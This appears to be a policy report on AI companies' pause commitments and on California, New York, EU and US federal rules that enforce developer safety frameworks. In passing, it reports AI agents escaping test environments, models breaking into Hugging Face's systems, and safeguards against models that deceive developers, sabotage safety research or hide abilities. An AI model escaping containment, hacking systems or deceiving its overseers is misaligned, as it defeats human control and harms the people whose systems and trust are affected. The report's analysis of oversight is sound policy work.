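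| Anthropic, summer 2026 | No general halt | Cyber evaluations and higher-risk training | Several weeks | Security incidents |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No general halt | Releases, wider internal use and pretraining | At least six weeks for pretraining; no date for releases | The company's own judgment, perhaps with public pressure |

The longest completed delay in the table, for Mythos, had the least basis in a written rule. That counts against the view that companies will stop only if they have committed to it in advance. Promises may still matter, because a company may pause by choice when the consequences are tolerable and need a promise only when pausing would do it serious harm. None of these cases involved a pause of many months while a rival was about to overtake the company, which is the situation the old commitments were written for.

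Promises most clearly affect preparation, as with Anthropic's classifiers in May 2025. OpenAI's framework gave the company a name for Astra's abilities and a list of questions to answer before release. The framework's effect on timing is much harder to measure because OpenAI never published the date it would otherwise have released Astra. The incident and the framework together delayed the release by a week if OpenAI had planned it for August 27, or by 24 days if it had planned it for August 10.

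The public record may also make companies look more prompt than they are, because they can choose which cases to announce. Suppose a company's models cross a threshold ten times, and the safeguards are nearly ready on four of those occasions. If the company announces only those four, its record shows four crossings and four prompt responses. The actual public record fits this pattern closely. Anthropic announced on the day its safeguards went live that it could not rule out that its model had reached the biological threshold, and OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in the same post that declared the model safe enough to release.

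OpenAI's warning of August 7 is the best evidence on the other side. OpenAI issued it before the safeguards were ready, and it invited scrutiny shortly before an expected stock market listing. The warning was based on a doubt, which the company could have kept investigating in private. A company that wanted only to look good would probably have waited. But OpenAI had just had a very public security failure, and it might have been less forthcoming otherwise.

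Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who works on AI standards, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. A developer could provide part of this with little effort by giving an outside evaluator its planned release date and its test for adequate safeguards before it knew the results, and letting the evaluator publish both afterward. Anthropic already has METR evaluators inside the company with employee-like access, so it could start with its January decision on whether to begin pretraining.

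## Can law make a developer keep its fallback?

So far, the law can do this only in part. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, but the developer decides what the framework promises and can change it. Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice have agreed to hold back or withdraw a model if its risks are unacceptable. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the law behind the Code. The US federal government relies on a voluntary accord. No developer is known to have paid a fine under any of these arrangements.

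| Instrument | What a developer owes if safeguards fall short | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026 | Whatever its own framework promises | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | Whatever its own framework promises | The state attorney general and financial regulator | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
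| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Not to proceed; to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary | The European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord, signed September 29, 2026 | To fix the problems that its own teams and auditors find | Nobody | None |

### California and New York: the developer writes the rule

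The California Legislature's *SB 53* puts its main duties on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework that describes its capability thresholds, its safeguards, and how it checks that these are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally. It must then follow that framework. The law firm Davis Polk points out that SB 53 is therefore more than a disclosure law, because each practice a developer describes creates a new legal risk for it.

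SB 53 does not itself set a fallback. The attorney general can sue a developer that promised in its framework to halt development when safeguards are late but carried on anyway. If the developer promised only to weigh the risk and publish its reasons, the attorney general can require only that.

SB 53 also lets the developer change its framework, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Suppose a developer has halted training, as its framework promised. On March 1 it replaces the halt with a duty to report, on March 2 it resumes training, and on March 30 it publishes the change and its reasons. It appears to have complied with the law throughout. In effect, SB 53 gives every promise in the framework a fallback, which is to explain why the promise was changed. The attorney general could act if the justification were missing or misleading,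 but the law sets no standard for how convincing it must be.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. The model in the earlier bond example earned $50 million a week, or $1 million in less than three and a half hours. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. If a court counted each day of an eight-week early release as a violation, the maximum would total $56 million, far below the extra $400 million in revenue.

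The law may do more by making breaches easier to discover. It bars retaliation against safety staff who report violations, and it requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Those summaries are confidential, though, so the public can't check them.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever the developer's own policy allowed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".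 The final version, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, follows California's law closely and drops the ban.

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a similar ban. Both legislatures have voted to require developers to hold back dangerous models, but neither requirement has taken effect.

New York's amended law still requires developers to implement, publish and adhere to a framework, according to Davis Polk (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level. The law's main advantage over California's may be that New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules as well as enforce them. The department might specify what a framework must contain, including what the developer must do when its safeguards aren't ready.

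### The first disputes over SB 53

The first public accusation came about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to its system card, this was the first model OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards at the High level of cyber capability against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without them. Nolan (2026) reported the company's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said that the extra safeguards apply only when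 High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found that the model lacked this autonomy.

OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found the wording unambiguous.

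OpenAI couldn't establish that the model had High cyber capability, but assumed that it did. It also couldn't definitively measure the model's autonomy, but in that case it accepted the evidence that the model fell short. Because of that second judgment, the safeguards weren't due. A framework that required caution about every part of a trigger would have made them due.

OpenAI explained its reading of the framework in the safety report it published with the model. SB 53 required a new text and a justification within 30 days if that reading was a material change to the framework, but nothing more if it was only an interpretation. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, so a developer may gain from unclear drafting.

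The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no official finding on the claim is publicly known. Fortune (2026) reported that the argument over the same safeguards resumed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a second accusation that the Midas Project made in September. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines three risk tiers for each of several dangers, including loss of control, but OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It had instead assessed the two later releases under its Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53.

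The text supports each side in part. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to review the tiers when it decides whether to accept a risk, and to publish "details of these assessments", but it doesn't clearly promise to publish the tiers. SB 53 separately requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model. The answer may depend on whether a report organized around a different framework can serve as that summary.

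### Why a binding promise may be a smaller one

A law that enforces whatever a company has written makes precise promises more expensive. Suppose a company considers promising to halt training if its filters catch less than 95 percent of dangerous requests. The added trust from customers and staff would be worth $5 million to the company, but there is a one in five chance that it will break the promise. If a breach costs $10 million in embarrassment, the expected cost is $2 million and the promise is worth making. If the law adds a fine, a lawsuit and a court order that bring the total to $50 million, the expected cost rises to $10 million. The company would then do better to promise "appropriate mitigations", because a breach of that promise would be hard to prove.

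A developer can also write one document to comply with the law and keep a separate voluntary policy. Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. It presented this as the framework the law requires and kept the RSP as a voluntary policy that could go beyond the law or differ from it. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) quotes the company's view that, because of SB 53, transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later".

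Two months later, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. That promise was in the RSP, so SB 53's rule on changes probably didn't apply and the state could not have demanded a justification. Anthropic published one anyway, so the withdrawal was public, but the law did nothing to prevent it.

OpenAI released its legal document in May 2026, three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and designated it, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. The document leaves out the instruction to halt development at the Critical level and has many qualifications. OpenAI estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and sets no tiers for harmful manipulation. One would expect this from a company that wanted to limit its legal exposure, but the timing proves little, because the EU's enforcement powers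 were also due to begin that August.

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep two documents. California and the EU define severe risks in their own ways, and a company may want to try stricter rules before it knows whether it can keep them. If every ambitious goal became enforceable on publication, companies would publish fewer of them. Keeping the documents separate does less harm if the legal one contains a serious fallback of its own, and whether it does depends on what the law requires the company to write.

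### Minimum content: the EU's answer

The EU limits a developer's choice of fallback. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

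Under Commitment 4 of the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a signatory defines measurable risk tiers, allows a safety margin, and decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. It may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if they are. If they are not, or soon won't be, it must:

- keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary
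- add safety or security measures
- repeat the risk assessment before it proceeds.

This is a stop fallback that covers both development and release, with no exception for cases where rivals are careless. A signatory still decides which risks are acceptable, but it has to justify its criteria to the Commission's AI Office. The office receives the full framework, while the public may see only a summary.

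The Code also has a well-designed fallback for outside testing. A signatory must generally have independent experts evaluate its model. It may go ahead without them only if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds no one qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The developer has to attempt the primary duty first and show evidence of the attempt, which American employers never had to do before giving workers earplugs.

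METR (2025) combines the requirements of the EU Code and SB 53 in a sample framework, marking which passages come from each. The framework sets out a process for comparing a model's risks with the tiers before any decision on development, release or use. One document can therefore meet both sets of requirements and still specify what happens when safeguards fall short.

The Code is voluntary, as the experts who led its drafting emphasize in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Commission can fine a signatory only for breaking the Act, not for departing from the Code itself.

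The Commission's powers took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the rules did. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these powers include requests for information, access to models and recalls. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. If a developer in talks with the AI Office offers to take particular measures, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. A developer that had offered to suspend a product until its filters worked could not release itself from the promise once the Commission had made it binding.

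The fines are large enough to affect a decision about timing. A developer with a turnover of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion, three times what the company in the bond example would gain by releasing its model eight weeks early. But if the developer expected only a one in four chance of paying the maximum, the expected fine would be $300 million, and the early release would still be profitable.

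The Commission is not yet known to have used these powers to stop a model. By mid-October 2026 it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such incidents because it exempts research and testing. If they are right, the Code's promise not to continue development may be hard to enforce until a model reaches the market.

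### Suing over what a company told the public

A second document offers less protection against laws on misleading statements, because those laws can apply to anything a company tells the public. SB 53 itself forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how a developer manages them. That ban could cover statements in a voluntary policy, unless the good-faith exemption applies.

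California has also turned to older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026. He served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office announced a lawsuit on November 15 in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

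The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaped agents for weeks, and admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has not ruled on these allegations.

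One reason for using older laws may be that SB 53 fits the incident badly. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, considers the gap a mistake. During debate on the bill, lawmakers narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, which for loss of control means death or injury. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

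The state is asking for an injunction as well as money. A court could order OpenAI to keep certain monitoring in place or to stop running certain tests without it, and OpenAI could not amend that order as it can amend a policy. But such a lawsuit comes after the damage, and it works best against definite claims. Evidence can disprove a claim of "constant oversight" but not "we take safety seriously." Companies may therefore respond to such suits by promising less, as with SB 53.

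Audits would address this more directly, because an auditor can report that a promise is too vague to check. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped that requirement. The final law only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

### The White House Accord and the power to stop training

The federal government has taken up audits, though without making them compulsory. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

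1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The Accord creates no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The article mentions that laws might follow.

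The Accord had no dates at first, but on December 3 the administration's AI task force and the companies set deadlines for what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls four central goals of a "nonbinding accord". Each company must set up its internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that the board reviews also have a January date.

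Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a date. The Accord also has no rule for the period between finding a fault and fixing it. If an auditor found in February that a company's monitoring didn't work, the company would have to fix it but could keep training and releasing models while it did so. The reports could still have legal effects. A company that told customers its controls worked after its auditor had found otherwise could face a lawsuit like California's.

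Other federal measures don't fill this gap. Newsday reports that the June executive order on government checks before release is also voluntary. A White House legislative proposal would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, listed the proposal in July as not yet enacted. If Congress passed it as proposed, it could remove the state laws that now hold developers to their frameworks.

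Amodei's November plan would let the government block risky training, but it remains a proposal, and Trump told foreign leaders that month that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation". The Commission's power to restrict or recall a model concerns the European market, so a developer that trained a dangerous model and used it only for its own research might never trigger it. Yet Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only to models doing automated research.
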